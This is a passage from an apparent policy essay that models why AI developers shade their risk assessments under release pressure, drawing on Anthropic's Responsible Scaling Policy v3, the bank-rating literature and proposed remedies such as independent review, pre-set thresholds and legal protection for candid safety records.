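- h is the cost of shading the figure however the company uses it, for instance because staff object or outsiders find out.
- m is what the company itself loses by acting on a figure that is too low. Harm to other people counts only if the company has to pay for it.

The understatement is then:

p − r = (a + b·v) / (2(h + b·m))

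The numbers below are invented, with a = 1 throughout.

| | v | m | h | Understatement if b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lending | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Public release of an AI model | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| The same release, if shading costs six times as much | 5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| A decision whose errors hurt the developer itself | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

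Binding the decision to the assessment makes the bank more honest and the developer much less honest. In general, the understatement grows with b if v/a is larger than m/h, which means that binding increases the incentive to report a low figure by a larger proportion than it increases the disincentive.

A less honest assessment can still be more useful. Suppose a rule forbids releasing models with a risk score of 50 or more, and a model's honest score is 70. A developer that can ignore its assessment publishes 68 and releases the model, while a developer that must follow it publishes 60 and holds the model back. If the honest score is 55, both release the model, but the first publishes 53 and the second publishes 45. Binding the decision therefore makes assessments less honest for models slightly above the threshold, but it prevents the release of much more dangerous ones. Whether that is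 worthwhile depends on how many models of each kind there are.

The equation also treats every point as equally valuable, but when a release depends on a threshold, the few points around it matter far more than the rest. Reporting 52% as 49% may allow a developer to launch, while reporting 20% as 18% gains it little. Examiners should therefore look most closely at results just below a threshold, like Cedar's revised 48%.

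### Pressure on assessors at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and gave his own views in a post on the day of its release. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached the next thresholds for weapons or automated research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, or nearly pausing it, potentially for years.

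Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

This is one person's account, and he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that hardly anyone had mentioned it. But the account isn't flattering to the company, and it matches what the model would predict for a large v.

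Anthropic was more willing to reach an unwelcome conclusion when the consequences were manageable. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on inconclusive evidence, when doing so no longer threatened the launch. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

Removing the threat of a pause did not make Anthropic's reports fully candid, though. Karnofsky expected honesty to become easier once the reports no longer had such severe consequences. Yet the public Risk Report of August 2026 left out the company's doubt about whether AI had already doubled the pace of its research. By then, as GovAI explains, crossing that threshold committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. A company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to publish a reassuring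 figure. The model includes those reasons in *a*.

### Remedies for a biased assessment

A developer can take its assessors out of the launch team's chain of command and stop rewarding them for launches. But the record in banking is discouraging. Basel II already required independent approval of ratings, and the German banks' estimates of their borrowers' probability of default were still too low.

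Separation is even harder at a company whose staff own shares. An evaluator with $1 million of shares loses $50,000 if a delay cuts the price by 5%, regardless of who manages her. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and suggest that a model's deployment or a rise in the company's value could have this effect. Paying assessors in cash instead of new shares would help, but wouldn't remove the incentive created by shares they already hold.

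Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too. Karnofsky explains that version 3.0 required external review only for extremely capable models, partly because suitable reviewers were hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that would review their employer. Anthropic has since started working with METR and the consultancy Accenture. A consultancy may depend less on such donors, but Homewood and colleagues found that consulting firms had little knowledge of advanced AI and little experience of compliance reviews.

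Setting the tests and thresholds in advance would have stopped Cedar from removing tasks after it saw the score. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. xAI's missing thresholds show how a developer can change its rules when convenient, but they don't show that fixed rules make assessments more accurate. Managers might instead choose an easier test at the start.

Tests also go out of date. According to Anthropic, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more capable models are available before the trials finish. A fixed rule should therefore specify what happens when a test is no longer informative, and someone outside the launch team should choose the replacement test.

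Comparing assessments with later events has the best evidence behind it, at least as a way to detect bias. Such a comparison exposed German banks' understatement of risk after supervisors had approved the banks' models. Behn and colleagues did not test whether banks would have reported more accurately if they had expected the comparison.

AI developers can test their risk assessments without waiting for a catastrophe by forecasting smaller events, such as successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or unauthorised actions by agents. Suppose evaluators give ten independent events a 10% chance each, and four of them happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of four or more happening was only about 1.3%. An outsider should count the events, because otherwise the company could improve its record by looking for them less carefully.

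Anthropic describes one such comparison in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared the results of an automated system for finding jailbreaks with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards between April and September 2026. It declared the roadmap goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but an examiner could repeat the comparison.

The last remedy is to use the same estimate for decisions where an error would hurt the developer. If Cedar wanted to rate its model at 48% for the public, it would also have to give the model whatever access to Cedar's own network the company's rules allow at 48%. This raises m, as in the bottom row of the table. The remedy works better for cyberattacks and misalignment than for biological weapons, because a model that helps a stranger make a weapon doesn't particularly endanger its developer's computers.

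Bank data only partly support this remedy. The German banks used their estimates of default probability internally, but this did not keep the estimates accurate, perhaps because many of the uses depended only on how the ratings ranked borrowers. A developer's internal rules should therefore depend on the value of the estimate itself. For example, a model could be barred from the company's code repository if its estimate is 50% or more. Even then, staff who want to use a powerful model in their research have a reason to prefer a low estimate.

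### The case against fixed commitments

Fixed rules can produce bad decisions even if the assessments are honest. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring its policy:

- Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, and its uncertainty made a weak case for action by others.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
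- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. A RAND report describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

Anthropic could have defined its future standards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky adds that a rigid rule can waste effort. To meet its security standard, Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected many less glamorous fixes. He considers the target for resisting jailbreaks a partial success, because it was ambitious but achievable and got busy teams across the company to cooperate. He also thinks a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

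Critics answered that the link between a finding and a pause had been the policy's main point. One commenter on LessWrong said that removing it broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based their careers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that the policy had always allowed revisions.

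The two sides partly agree. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz prefers an open change to a quiet one just before a release. He worries most that Anthropic will now be able to justify almost any release by pointing to less careful competitors. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged the political environment, but argued that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more.

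GovAI compares three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept its promise and paused, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. GovAI prefers the third option, dropping the promise and explaining why, but would still have liked more unconditional promises, such as board approval for any model above a set level of capability.

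Most of this dispute is about whether one company should promise to stop unilaterally, which a use test doesn't require. A rule can call for a smaller step, and managers can depart from it if they record their reasons and get approval. A rule can also cover ambiguous results. For example, it might limit a model's cyber tools to vetted firms if evaluators can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. A company can follow that rule without giving up much, so its evaluators are under less pressure to find the model safe. A promise to pause for years because of an unclear result gives the company strong reasons to distort the result or drop the promise.

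The objection about rivals is also weaker if the same requirement applies to all of them. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, argued that they create urgency but are no substitute for regulation. Mathur reports that a law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would let regulators block training, internal deployment or release if they found the risk unacceptable. The law might still not cover foreign companies. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so delaying every American developer by a few weeks would probably not end their lead, but delaying them by a year might.

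### Legal risk and candid records

An honest assessment can also become evidence of negligence in court, a risk that Homewood and colleagues see in compliance reviews. A use test would create more such evidence, because managers would have to justify every exception in writing. A note saying that they had rated the risk high and released the model anyway would help a plaintiff's lawyer as much as an examiner. The company's lawyers might therefore advise staff to discuss their doubts only by phone.

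The risk is greatest for a company that ignores its assessments. If Alder can show that it found a danger and restricted the model as its rule required, the record may help its defence. But a reasonable decision can look reckless after a disaster, especially if one evaluator left a written objection, so even a careful company has some reason to put less in writing.

Other industries protect some safety information from this kind of use. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A 2005 law lets American hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations without making those analyses available for use in most lawsuits, but it doesn't protect the patients' original records. American banks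 can give their supervisors legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else.

These arrangements show that lawmakers can protect a safety report without hiding the events it describes. They are weaker evidence of candour, because a large number of reports shows that people are willing to come forward, but those reports may still leave things out.

A law on AI developers could follow the hospital model by protecting interviews with the examiner, staff surveys and reviews written after an incident. It should leave the original assessments, the rules and the minutes of release committees open to the courts. Otherwise a developer could hide an ignored warning by including it in a protected review. The banking rule would also help by letting examiners read privileged documents, which METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes.

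Protection would not stop a company from keeping poor records on purpose. The Basel Committee addressed this problem by making banks prove that they use their ratings. An examiner could likewise treat a release without adequate records as one the assessment did not govern. A developer's lawyers would then have to weigh the chance of a future lawsuit against the likelihood of failing the next examination.
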